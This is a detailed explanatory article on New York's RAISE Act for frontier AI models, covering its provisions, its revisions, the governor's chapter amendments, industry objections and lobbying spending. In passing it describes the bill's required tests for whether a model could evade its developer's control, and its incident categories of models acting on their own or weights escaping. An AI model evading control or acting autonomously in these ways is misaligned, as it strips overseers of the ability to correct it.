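# Tech industry lobbying against New York's RAISE Act

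## What the RAISE Act required when it passed, and how a governor can change a passed bill

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law on frontier models, the most powerful and expensive AI models that companies train. The state legislature passed it on 12 June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, on condition that the legislature rewrite it based largely on a California law, and she signed the rewritten text on 27 March 2026. In the six months between the vote and the first signature, technology trade groups and a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill. Two of the bill's four original requirements had been removed before the vote, so judging what the campaign achieved requires knowing exactly what the legislature passed.

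### Where the bill came from

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the State Assembly, introduced the bill on 5 March 2025. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, also a Democrat, introduced it in the Senate on 27 March. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Bores has a master's degree in machine learning and previously worked at the data company Palantir for several years, then at startups.

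When the New York bill appeared, MultiState's *The RAISE Act* reported that Bores had taken inspiration from SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047 prompted large lobbying campaigns by the technology industry, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Mondaq's *New York Advances Frontier AI Bill* (2025) describes the RAISE Act as an attempt to learn from SB 1047's failure.

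The bill's other starting point was the voluntary safety commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Bores told Transformer that the companies had not lived up to the spirit of those commitments, because they were skipping the right safety checks and releasing models without public safety documentation. That is a sponsor's reading of their conduct, but the legal gap he wanted to close was real. As Gounardes (2025) pointed out in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, many large developers had promised to write safety plans, but no law required them to. The same statement cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat.

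### The duties in the passed bill

The legislature voted on the third print of the bill, S6953-B, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). Its duties applied to "large developers" of "frontier models", and the definitions of both terms depend on how much computing is used in training.

The bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a computing cost above $100 million. (The summary in BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) joins the two tests with "or", but the bill's text requires both.) A smaller model also qualified if its developer had spent more than $5 million on computing to make it from a frontier model by knowledge distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies often make cheaper versions of their flagship models this way.

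The bill defined a large developer as a company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. The total mattered only for companies that distilled models, because anyone who trained an original frontier model had already spent more than $100 million. A company that spent $6 million distilling someone else's model would have made a frontier model, but it would not be covered until its total spending on such models exceeded $100 million. Universities doing academic research were exempt. The definition had no revenue test, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could qualify.

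In *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), MultiState expected the law to reach OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and few others. It applied to any frontier model "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, so it would have reached these companies wherever they were based.

Most of the duties refer to "critical harm", which the bill defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by a large developer's model. The harm had to come from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. An AI-assisted fraud that cost $2 billion would not have counted if people directed it throughout.

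Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write and implement a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe reasonable protections against critical harm and cybersecurity measures against theft or misuse of the model. It had to describe in detail the tests for dangerous capabilities, including tests of whether the model could evade its developer's control and whether someone could modify it or combine it with other software to make it more dangerous. The developer also had to name senior staff responsible for compliance.

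The developer then had to publish the protocol, with redactions for reasons such as trade secrets, public safety and privacy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Those offices could ask for a fuller copy, with only the redactions that federal law required. The developer also had to record its test results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, keep the records until five years after the model went out of use, and review the protocol every year. "Deploying" included a company's own use of a model for anything beyond developing it, evaluating models or complying with the law, so a company that kept a powerful model in-house could still have these duties.

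The requirements described so far were mostly about paperwork and disclosure, but one sentence of the bill barred a large developer from deploying any frontier model whose release or use would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The sentence does not make the ban depend on what the developer itself concluded about the model, though Transformer and MultiState both describe it that way. The attorney general could have sued over a release that the company's own tests had cleared, and a court would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant, since the bill did not define the word. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable".

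A large developer also had to report each "safety incident" within 72 hours of learning about it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. Besides critical harm itself, the bill listed four kinds of incident:

- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request;
- theft, leak or escape of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model);
- critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
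- unauthorized use of a model.

An event on this list counted only if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so routine glitches and minor account breaches would not have counted. The report needed only the date, the reason the event qualified, and a plain description.

Only the attorney general could enforce the bill. She could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for any later one, depending on severity, and could ask a court to order a company to stop violating the law. The bill expressly gave private citizens no right to sue under it. It was to take effect 90 days after becoming law.

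### Three prints in eleven weeks

The Senate printed three versions of the bill. The action log in Open States' *S 6953* (2025) dates them to 27 March, 3 June and 9 June, while BillTrack50 dates the last to 10 June. Comparing the versions shows how much the sponsors gave up before anyone voted.

| Provision | 27 March | 3 June | 9 June (passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual outside audit | Yes | Yes | No |
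| Whistleblower protections | Yes | Yes | No |
| Duties before training, for a company about to become a large developer | Write and publish a protocol | Write a protocol and send it to the state | None |
| Maximum fine, first violation and later ones | 5%, then 15% of total computing cost | $10 million, then $30 million | $10 million, then $30 million |
| Court may hold affiliated companies jointly liable | Yes | Yes | No |
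| Distilled models that count as frontier models | All | All | Those costing over $5 million in computing |

The audit requirement was the largest provision removed from the bill. The New York State Senate's original print required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and give them unredacted material. The auditor would write a signed report listing any failures to comply, and the developer would publish it with redactions. Some law-firm summaries still list this audit among the passed bill's duties, but the print of 9 June contains no audit section. MultiState links the deletion to concerns about cost and effectiveness for developers, which industry groups also raised against other parts of the bill. Within days of the vote, California's expert working group on frontier models published a final report that recommended third-party audits.

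The whistleblower section would have barred large developers and their contractors from punishing employees who told the company or the attorney general about an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, even if the company was obeying the law. A worker who suffered retaliation could have received up to $10,000 from the company. Bores's office said the section was deleted because New York's Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of this conduct. The strength of that explanation depends on whether the Labor Law protects everyone named in the deleted section, including unpaid advisers and corporate officers.

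Other edits drew less notice but would have mattered to a company's lawyers. Under the New York State Senate's June 3 print, if someone used a model to help build a weapon, the harm counted against the developer if its activities had made the act "substantially easier or more likely". The passed bill required that the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, that the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and that the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. The earlier prints also covered crimes that a model committed with "limited" human intervention, while the passed bill required "no meaningful" intervention. The sponsors also narrowed "compute cost" to the final training run, which excludes earlier experiments and abandoned runs.

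Some changes did not favor the companies. The original fines were percentages of what a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models. The fixed amounts that replaced them were higher for any developer that had spent less than $200 million. For a developer that had spent $100 million, the maximum first fine rose from $5 million under the March text to $10 million under the June texts. For one that had spent $1 billion, it fell from $50 million to $10 million. The sponsors also restored the attorney general as a direct recipient of protocols and incident reports, a role that the 3 June print had left to the homeland security division.

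The campaign that followed passage cannot account for any of these deletions. It is harder to tell whether companies influenced them earlier. Bores told Transformer in October 2025 that he had given the top AI companies affected by the bill an early draft about a year before, and a second draft in December 2024, before the bill was introduced. He said some groups responded with "very substantive engagement", while others offered no comments and later became some of the loudest groups spending money to kill the bill. He singled out "venture capital groups in California". This is one side's account, given while the bill was still being fought over, and Bores did not name the companies that commented or tie any particular edit to a request. The narrower causation test and the "final training run" wording look like changes a developer would ask for, but the public texts don't show whether one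 did.

### From passage to signature

The remaining provisions had broad support in Albany. PRIA's *New York S 6953*, a copy of the legislative record, shows that the Senate Rules Committee approved the bill 20–0 and the full Senate passed it 58–1, both on 12 June. The Assembly substituted the Senate's bill for its own identical text and passed it the same day. The Senate sponsors included two Republicans, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo.

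New York's procedure allows a governor to change a bill even after a vote like that, as MultiState explains.

1. **Passage.** Both houses approve the same text. The governor's deadline does not start yet.
2. **Waiting.** The state constitution sets no date by which the legislature must send a passed bill to the governor. Legislative rules do set limits for bills that pass the Assembly first, but when the Senate has passed a bill first, as with the RAISE Act, the sponsor can ask to hold it. By long custom, lawmakers wait until the governor asks for a bill. For a controversial one that can mean December.
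3. **Delivery.** Now the clock starts. The governor has 10 days, not counting Sundays, or 30 days if the legislature is out of session.
4. **Decision.** The governor can sign the bill, veto it, or sign it as part of a deal to change it.

The changes in such a deal are called chapter amendments. The governor's office typically sends the legislature a redline, a marked-up version of the bill, and negotiates it with legislative leaders and the sponsor. If they agree, the governor signs the original bill, and the leaders introduce a separate bill containing the changes. No law requires the legislature to pass the second bill, but no legislature has yet refused. According to MultiState, Hochul has used chapter amendments more than any of her predecessors, on roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her.

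The changes can be technical corrections, or they can replace the entire bill. For the RAISE Act, the amending bill that the New York State Senate published repealed the whole article the signed bill had created and replaced it with a new one.

The legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025 and delivered it to Governor Hochul 180 days later, on 9 December. She signed it ten days after that. There was a similar delay in 2023 with a bill to ban non-compete agreements. Lawmakers passed it in June, and Hochul asked for the bill to be delivered on 22 December and then vetoed it.

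This arrangement is close to ideal for a lobbyist who has lost the vote. Until June, opponents of the RAISE Act had to persuade majorities of legislators, who had to vote in public. They then had half a year to lobby one governor and her staff, who were negotiating in private. They also didn't need a veto, which would have meant asking Hochul to reject a bill that all but one of the senators voting had supported. They could instead ask her to raise a threshold or delete a clause, a request that is much easier to grant. The sponsors had to bargain knowing that she could still veto the whole bill if they refused her terms.

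The vote on the amendments offers little protection against this, since by then the legislature is carrying out a deal its leaders have already made. The Senate passed the rewrite of the RAISE Act on 28 January 2026 by 58 votes to 1, the same count as for the original (PRIA, *New York S 8828*, 2026).

In June 2025 MultiState predicted a second round of lobbying, a "tsunami" like the one over SB 1047. By October, insiders told Transformer that an outright veto was unlikely, but they feared the bill would be weakened.

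Part of the reason was that California had by then passed its own frontier-model law. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener introduced a more modest bill, SB 53. In early 2025 it contained two of the old bill's less controversial provisions, whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster for AI, and MultiState expected Wiener to add safety provisions after Newsom's working group made its recommendations. The final law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, mainly requires disclosure. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and it places most of its duties, including publishing a safety plan, on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom signed it in September 2025, before the RAISE Act had been delivered to Hochul. From then on, anyone who wanted the New York bill cut back could offer Hochul California's law as a replacement.

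## The objections of industry groups and the sponsors' replies

The campaign against the RAISE Act began months before California's SB 53 became law and could be offered to Hochul as a substitute. In May and June 2025, most of the industry groups wanted New York to drop its bill altogether. A few of their objections identify real problems, but others rest on misreadings of the bill or describe provisions that the sponsors had already deleted.

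### The opponents and their letters

Tech:NYC, the technology industry's local trade group, represents Google and Meta, according to National Law Review's *The Coming Battle Over New York's RAISE Act* (2025). The Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) are national trade associations. The AI Alliance represents developers of open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Its members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, as Andrews reported in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. At least two of these groups therefore represented Meta, one of the few companies that MultiState expected the bill to cover.

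The American Innovators Network says it speaks for "Little Tech". City & State's *'Little tech' lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* describes it as a coalition of early-stage AI startups and venture capital firms, including Andreessen Horowitz. A separate group of New York investors wrote to legislative leaders on 29 May, in a letter that appears in Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025). Thirty people and one firm signed it, and ten of the thirty were from the venture firm USV.

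The earliest of the letters, dated 12 May, is a joint letter that the R Street Institute published as *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). The organizations that signed it were the Chamber of Progress, SIIA, CCIA, NetChoice, the Business Software Alliance, the startup advocacy group Engine, and two think tanks, R Street and TechFreedom. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute signed in a personal capacity.

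The dates of the objections matter because the sponsors were still rewriting the bill. The later objections were a public statement from Tech:NYC (2025) and letters from the AI Alliance (2025), CCIA (2025) and NetChoice's policy director, Patrick Hedger, who wrote *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Opponent | Senate text at the time | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
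| 12 May | Joint letter | 27 March print | Reconsider the bill |
| 29 May | New York investors | 27 March print | Reconsider the audit and liability provisions |
| 10 June | AI Alliance | 9 June print | Do not move the bill forward |
| 17 June | CCIA, NetChoice | Passed bill | Veto |
| 18 June | Tech:NYC | Passed bill | Work with the industry on a different framework |

The Chamber of Progress and the American Innovators Network also asked Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. The industry was seeking vetoes of a health data bill and a social media bill at the same time, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Gov. Hochul Pressed by Industry to Block Tech Safety Bills* (2025).

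### Startups and the $100 million threshold

Brianna January of the Chamber of Progress called the bill "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter of the bill, quoted this in *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025) and replied that none of the 9,000 would have to do anything. The joint letter, which the Chamber of Progress had signed a month earlier, gave the number of AI startups in New York as just over 2,000. Tech:NYC also warned of heavy burdens on startups, though its statement covered several bills.

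Mowshowitz was right about almost any startup. Suppose a company in Brooklyn sells software for drafting leases, built on another company's frontier model, and has spent $3 million on computing to adapt that model. Even if a court decided that the adapted version was itself a frontier model, the startup's spending would be far below the more than $100 million that makes a company a large developer. It would not have to write a protocol or report incidents, and it would not face the fines. Under the New York State Senate's final print of the bill, however, a company that bought all the intellectual property rights in a frontier model became the large developer in the seller's place, whatever it had spent on training. Such a purchase would be unusual, and downloading or licensing a model would not have had this effect.

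Suppose a company has spent $150 million on computing to train one model, using more than 10^26 operations. If all the money went on the final training run, the company is a large developer, even with no customers. Before releasing the model in New York, it must write, publish and implement a safety and security protocol, send the state a copy, keep its test records and put safeguards in place. If $60 million instead went on experiments and abandoned runs, the final run cost $90 million, so the model is not a frontier model and the company has no duties under the bill. Owning its own chips would not help the company fall below the cost threshold, because the bill priced training runs at published cloud rates.

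The American Innovators Network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, a web page asking readers to demand a veto, says the $100 million threshold counts spending over a company's whole life, including all the research behind its models, so "every startup will eventually be covered". Spending did add up over a company's life, but only the final training runs of frontier models counted. A startup could have spent $10 million a year on smaller models for thirty years without adding anything to its total.

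The network also predicted that more efficient training would bring more organizations under the bill. The cost test makes that unlikely, because as computing gets cheaper, more models trained with 10^26 operations will fall below the $100 million threshold. The AI Alliance had argued that the amount of computing is a "bad proxy" for risk because smaller, more efficient models were already competing with the largest ones. That objection is better, but it implies that the bill would have missed some dangerous models, and it gives little reason to think the bill would have crushed small companies.

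On distillation, the network warned that the bill reached models costing "just $5 million", but did not mention that their developer would still have to pass the $100 million total. Bores said in spring 2025 on Nathan Labenz's podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* that a company that only distilled models would need about twenty at that price to reach that total. He had included distillation largely in response to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, because he did not want the rules to bind only the companies that reached the frontier first. He thought the bill would cover fewer than ten companies, or possibly slightly more.

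Andreessen Horowitz's *What counts as an AI startup* presents a more serious version of the startup argument. In it, investing partner Guido Appenzeller and head of AI policy Matt Perault discuss why thresholds based on computing or training costs fail to spare startups. A young laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell is a startup in the venture capital sense, and the passed bill could have covered it. Transformer gave Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, as a likely example. Whether the law should spare such a laboratory depends on the threshold's purpose. Training costs, which the sponsors chose, are a rough guide to how powerful a model might be. Revenue, which California chose, is a better guide to how easily a company can pay for compliance.

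The network also argued that the bill duplicated internal safety protocols that many developers already follow. If so, complying would have cost those developers little, which seems inconsistent with the network's warning of crushing costs. Bores agreed that companies had made such promises, and told Andrews that the bill held them to "even less than what they promised". He argues that the promises should be binding because competition pushes companies to cut testing. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, he describes one company that tests a model for six months while a rival tests for three and launches first. The slower company loses customers and cuts its own testing next time. A legal minimum would limit how far each could cut.

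Other exchanges were less substantive. The network warned in its memo of opposition that teachers and domestic violence support providers could face legal trouble for using AI, although the RAISE Act placed no duties on users. The memo also attacked two other AI bills, which may explain the warning. Bores responded to the network in City & State by attacking Andreessen Horowitz over an unrelated hire.

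### Liability for other people's misuse

Nearly all the letters objected that the bill would hold developers responsible for crimes committed with their models. The joint letter compared this to blaming a carmaker for every road accident. Hedger said that nobody holds a carmaker liable when a driver speeds.

The passed bill was much narrower than that. It gave injured people no new right to sue and did not treat a criminal's misuse of a model as a violation in itself. To win a penalty, the attorney general would have had to show that the developer had breached one of its own duties, for instance by releasing a model without appropriate safeguards. A harm inflicted by another person counted as critical harm only if it met the stricter causation test added on 9 June. The Senate's final print also allowed a developer to argue in court that someone else was responsible.

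Gounardes also used a car comparison, saying that nobody would let a child ride without a seatbelt or airbags. His comparison fits the RAISE Act better. Under existing law, drivers are responsible for speeding, but manufacturers are still responsible for building reasonably safe cars.

A weaker form of the objection has some force. The bill required large developers to test whether people could misuse or modify their models and then to take appropriate precautions, so they would have had to predict what strangers would do with a general-purpose tool. The bill also left other laws in place, so a person suing for ordinary negligence could have tried to use a breach of the RAISE Act as evidence.

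CCIA also claimed that the bill "would ban standard safeguards" and eliminate the legal protections developers use to manage this risk. The passed bill contains no such ban. The claim probably comes from a clause in the New York State Senate's March version of the bill, which voided contract terms that waived liability for violating the act or shifted it to customers. The sponsors removed that clause before the vote, but CCIA repeated the claim five days after the vote. Even the March clause covered only liability under the act, so it would not have affected the general disclaimers in an open-source license. At the end of June, National Law Review still said that the bill eliminated existing legal protections.

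### Open-source models

The New York investors feared that individuals and small teams would find it "difficult, if not impossible" to release open-source models, but the bill's $100 million threshold exempts anyone working on a small budget. The AI Alliance raised a stronger objection about the large developers whose free models small companies use. If the bill led Meta to stop releasing its biggest models openly, a startup with no duties under the bill would still lose access to them. The alliance predicted a "de facto ban" on large open models in New York and expected providers to forbid New York companies from using them.

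The bill prohibited only releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so "ban" overstates it. But companies do have less control over open models than closed ones. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it and cut off a dangerous customer. Once it has published the weights, it can do neither, and users can remove the safeguards.

When Labenz asked about Meta on *The Cognitive Revolution*, Bores replied that the bill was agnostic about open and closed models. Developers could monitor a model on their own platform, restrict powerful features to trusted customers, or publish it, but they had to weigh the risks of each choice. This position is consistent, but it does not resolve the alliance's hardest case. The test for harms inflicted by other people was whether "alternative design, or security measures, or safety protocols" could have prevented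 the harm. The bill's text does not specify whether keeping the weights private was one such measure. If a court had decided that it was, the decision to publish could itself have counted against the developer.

### Audits and approval before release

The joint letter and the investors' letter both criticized the annual outside audit, which was still in the bill when they were written. The sponsors deleted it on 9 June. The investors argued that there were too few qualified auditors and that an unproven profession would gain great power over product development. They also warned that audits would delay development, though the March text did not make an audit a condition of release. The duty to hire an auditor began when the law took effect or 90 days after a company first became a large developer, whichever was later.

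Bores had said on *The Cognitive Revolution* that the bill largely let companies "grade their own homework", with the audit and the requirement to be reasonable as the two checks on them. After the deletion, only the requirement to be reasonable remained in the passed bill. The investors had asked legislators to reconsider the audit and liability provisions, and eleven days later the sponsors had removed the audit and narrowed the liability test. The letter may have prompted these changes, but other opponents had made the same complaints, and the texts don't show who persuaded the sponsors. The American Innovators Network's page calling for a veto still lists "external review" among the possible burdens.

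The joint letter also said the bill might require "affirmative approval" before a company could release or significantly update a model. Neither the March print nor the passed bill contained an approval step. A developer had to send the state its protocol but did not have to wait for an answer. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a release, but she would have to bring a case and win it.

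The same letter objected to how the March text calculated fines, saying that it tied them to spending on computing and to "personnel headcount". The claim about computing was correct, but the one about headcount seems to come from the whistleblower section, which set a penalty for each employee who suffered retaliation, regardless of how many people the company employed. The sponsors later dropped the link to computing costs, though that did not make the fines smaller for every company.

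### "Reasonable" and "appropriately"

Hedger listed four phrases in the passed bill that he considered dangerously ambiguous: "unreasonable risk", "reasonably foreseeable", "reasonable protections" and "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm". But "reasonably foreseeable" does not belong on the list, because it limited what counted against a developer by excluding harms that nobody could have predicted. The AI Alliance made a similar complaint about the same clause a day after the sponsors added it.

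The other three phrases did create duties, backed by fines. Bores replied on *The Cognitive Revolution* that "reasonable" is an old and familiar legal standard, and that a bill about a fast-changing technology can't list every test a company should run. He said he had received about as many comments asking for more detail as for less. Opponents were divided too. The signers of the joint letter disliked "fixed documentation criteria" that progress might make obsolete, while the AI Alliance wanted clearer standards.

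New York already used this kind of wording elsewhere. In his article for Transformer, Bores cited the state's 2017 cybersecurity rules for financial companies and the SHIELD Act of 2019, which requires businesses that hold New Yorkers' data to protect it. The attorney general has won cases under the state's data security laws, and Bores observed that "Wall Street did not relocate to Delaware". The comparison is a good answer to the claim that such laws drive an industry away, but a less convincing one to the complaint about vagueness. Companies can judge their data security against long-established practice, whereas in 2025 there was little agreement on how to test a model for its ability to help build a weapon, or on what result should stop a release. Courts would have had to settle those questions in the early cases, at some developer's expense.

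### Conflicting state laws and reach beyond New York

The signers of the joint letter complained that New York was trying to regulate developers across the country, whatever their ties to the state. The March print supported their complaint, since it contained no geographic limit. The passed bill had one, but it changed little in practice for a company with a popular product. Bores told Labenz that offering a model in New York through an app store would be enough to bring it under the bill. He wanted this so that foreign developers could not sell there on easier terms.

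Hedger wanted Congress to act instead and warned of "an untenable compliance nightmare" if every state wrote its own rules. The sponsors agreed that a federal law would be better, but Gounardes told Transformer that Congress "can't seem to legislate its way out of a paper bag". Bores said in Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025) that fifty permanent sets of rules would be bad, and that he would count it a failure if the RAISE Act were still the only standard in five or ten years. But he argued that states can experiment because they revise their laws often. In 2023, Congress passed 27 laws and New York passed 774.

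The objection that state laws would conflict was the only industry objection that grew stronger as the year went on. In June the conflict was hypothetical, because no other state had a comparable law on frontier models. After Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September, companies could point to two texts with different thresholds and reporting duties.

### Compelled speech

Hedger also raised a constitutional objection, based on a case that NetChoice itself had brought. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a California law that required online businesses to report on how their services might harm children. The court found that making a business give opinions about its own product's potential harms compels speech, which raises First Amendment problems. Hedger argued that requiring AI companies to describe how they would "reduce the risk of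 critical harm" does the same.

New York is outside the Ninth Circuit, so its courts would not have had to follow that ruling. The argument also applies better to some parts of the protocol than to others. Naming the executive in charge or describing a test procedure is mostly factual, while explaining why certain protections are adequate involves the kind of judgment that troubled the court. Bores often pointed out that leading companies had already agreed to publish safety plans. That is relevant to how burdensome the requirement would be, but a company that publishes voluntarily has not accepted that the state may order it to. Copying California's law would not have removed the problem either, since SB 53 also requires companies to publish safety plans.

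### Empire AI

The signers of the joint letter asked why, if frontier models were so dangerous, the bill exempted Empire AI, the state-backed computing project for New York's universities. Neither the March print nor the passed bill mentions Empire AI, but both exempted accredited colleges and universities doing academic research. That would have covered much of the project's work, though not clearly the consortium itself. Bores defended the academic exemption on *The Cognitive Revolution* by saying that academic researchers don't face the same commercial pressure to skip safety steps. This is only a partial answer, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous if a university developed it. The final law exempted the Empire AI consortium by name, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

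### From a veto to California's law

Tech:NYC changed its request more visibly than any other group. In a statement on 18 June, it said the RAISE Act "misses the mark" and offered to work with lawmakers on something better, but did not describe an alternative. The statement does not mention a veto, though National Law Review reported twelve days later that the group had strongly urged one. By December, Tech:NYC had a specific alternative. Its president, Julie Samuels, called on Hochul and the sponsors to bring New York's rules into line with California's, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations*. If both states had similar frameworks, she said, "we've just created a national standard".

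Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported on 11 December that AI companies and startups had also been urging changes that would make the bill more like SB 53. For a group such as Tech:NYC, this was a better request than a veto because it addressed the complaint about conflicting laws and let Hochul sign an AI safety bill. California's revenue threshold would also exempt young companies from most of the duties, however much they spent on training.

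Gounardes and Bores drew the opposite lesson from California's SB 53. On the day Newsom signed it, Gounardes and Bores (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores*, said it proved that safeguards on advanced AI were "both necessary and possible", and they urged New York to act. They regarded California's law as a minimum that New York should exceed. Bores had no objection to copying California in principle. He told Labenz that he had once copied, word for word, a California law that stopped employers from claiming inventions workers made in their own time, and that technology companies supported his bill because it gave them no extra work. But copying SB 53 would have meant giving up the RAISE Act's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

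## Lobbyists, advertisements and campaign money

Opponents took their requests to Hochul through hired lobbyists, advertisements and campaign fundraising, and public records show the cost of only part of this effort. New York requires lobbyists to disclose their clients and fees, but nobody has to report what a company told a legislator about a draft. Google and Meta publish data on political advertising, and super PACs report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

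### Talks with companies and registered lobbying

The industry may have spent very little to win the largest concession before the vote, the removal of the outside audit. In November 2025 Bores said he had consulted large AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, while drafting and redrafting the bill. Those negotiations led to the removal of the audit, which he said the industry refused to accept, according to Bellan (2025), in *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*. In his October account, he had not tied any particular edit to a company's request. The November account rests only on his word, and he had a reason to stress how much he had already given up, since a super PAC had just announced that it would try to defeat him.

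After the vote, lobbyists turned to Hochul. In August, Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, another California investor in startups, were backing a lobbying push for a veto. The best-documented spending is by the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs. Transformer found in state disclosure records that the network had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in 2025, for work in Albany and across the state.

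In one of those contracts, the network hired the firm J Strategies for "hyperlocal activation services". The firm was to recruit New Yorkers who would take the network's side and "champion responsible AI", and to organize "grassroots mobilization" through social media, online petitions and community outreach. San Francisco Public Press calls this astroturf, a paid campaign that imitates a spontaneous one, though it attributes the effort to the super PAC Leading the Future instead of the network. The people a firm recruits may sincerely hold the views they express, but an official who receives their messages can't tell how many of them would have written anyway. The contract describes a plan and doesn't show how many people J Strategies recruited.

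Less is public about the companies that the bill would have covered. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) reports that a handful of large technology companies had increased their spending on AI policy since 2023, according to filings with the state's lobbying commission. Its companion article, *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025), adds that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their spending on "bills like the RAISE Act".

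Most lobbying filings cover several bills at once. If a lobbyist on a retainer of $10,000 a month discusses the RAISE Act, a health data bill and a social media bill with the same official, the filing gives one sum for all three. The filings can therefore show that Alphabet and Meta lobbied on the RAISE Act, but not how much they spent on it.

Anthropic registered to lobby in New York for the first time in July 2025, the month after the vote. Registration does not show which side a company took, so Anthropic's New York spending counts toward AI companies' total lobbying expenses but cannot be counted as opposition to the RAISE Act on that basis alone. San Francisco Public Press reported that in California, Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying over SB 53 and then became the only major AI company to support it publicly.

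### Advertisements and text messages

The American Innovators Network also advertised directly to voters. According to ad records that Transformer reviewed, it spent almost $60,000 on Google ads against the RAISE Act between late June and early October 2025, and those ads appeared more than 6 million times. It also spent between $57,000 and almost $70,000 on Facebook ads from the start of June to early August, and those appeared about 2 million times. Only some of the Facebook ads were about the RAISE Act, so its total spending on ads about the bill is uncertain.

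These figures count every showing, and one person may have seen the same ad many times. The network paid about one cent per showing on Google and three cents on Facebook, prices that bought only a brief view. Some of the Facebook ads also gave viewers a form letter to send to Hochul's office.

The network also ran ads on X warning that overregulation could destroy thousands of technology jobs, but X does not publish what advertisers spend. David Dayen of *The American Prospect* reported that the network texted New Yorkers urging them to oppose the bill, but he gave no cost for the texts. Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press that the texts claimed the RAISE Act would "destroy rainbows, and cookies and chocolate". Transformer reported in October that the network had spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising, so most or all of that spending dates from the summer and early autumn.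 The San Francisco Public Press article instead places it in the weeks before Hochul's December deadline.

The AI Alliance began advertising on Meta's platforms on 23 November, close to the deadline. It spent between $17,000 and $25,000, and its ads may have reached more than two million people, according to Meta's Ad Library data reported in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025). The ads said that the bill would stifle job growth and slow an industry with 400,000 high-tech jobs in New York.

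The alliance's members include companies such as Meta and IBM, but also New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth, Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Notre Dame, Louisiana State University, and the engineering schools of Yale and Penn. Field asked these institutions whether they knew of the campaign. Only Northeastern replied, and it had not commented by the time she published. Membership does not show that a university approved or paid for the ads. The universities also had little to fear from the bill because it exempted their academic research.

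### The supporters' campaign

San Francisco Public Press counted 79 letters to legislators about the bill, 73 of them in support. The supporters included AI safety groups, startups, venture capital firms and independent experts, which undercuts the idea that "Little Tech" was united against it. Labor groups and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also supported the bill. The count is a rough measure, since the opponents' joint letter would count once even though eight organizations signed it.

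Supporters also cited a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers backed the bill. Transformer and San Francisco Public Press both repeat the figure, but neither names the pollster or sponsor or gives the wording of the question. The wording matters because few people outside Albany and the technology industry are likely to have heard of the RAISE Act, so most respondents were probably reacting to the pollster's description of it. A question that mentioned bioweapons and safety plans would probably have drawn more support than one that mentioned $30 million fines and lost jobs. The poll is reasonable evidence that the idea of the bill was popular, but weak evidence of whether voters would have minded Hochul raising a threshold or removing a clause.

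On 12 December, more than 150 parents wrote to Hochul asking her to sign the bill as the legislature had passed it. Some of them said they had lost children to the harms of chatbots and social media. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns for tighter rules on large technology companies, published the letter.

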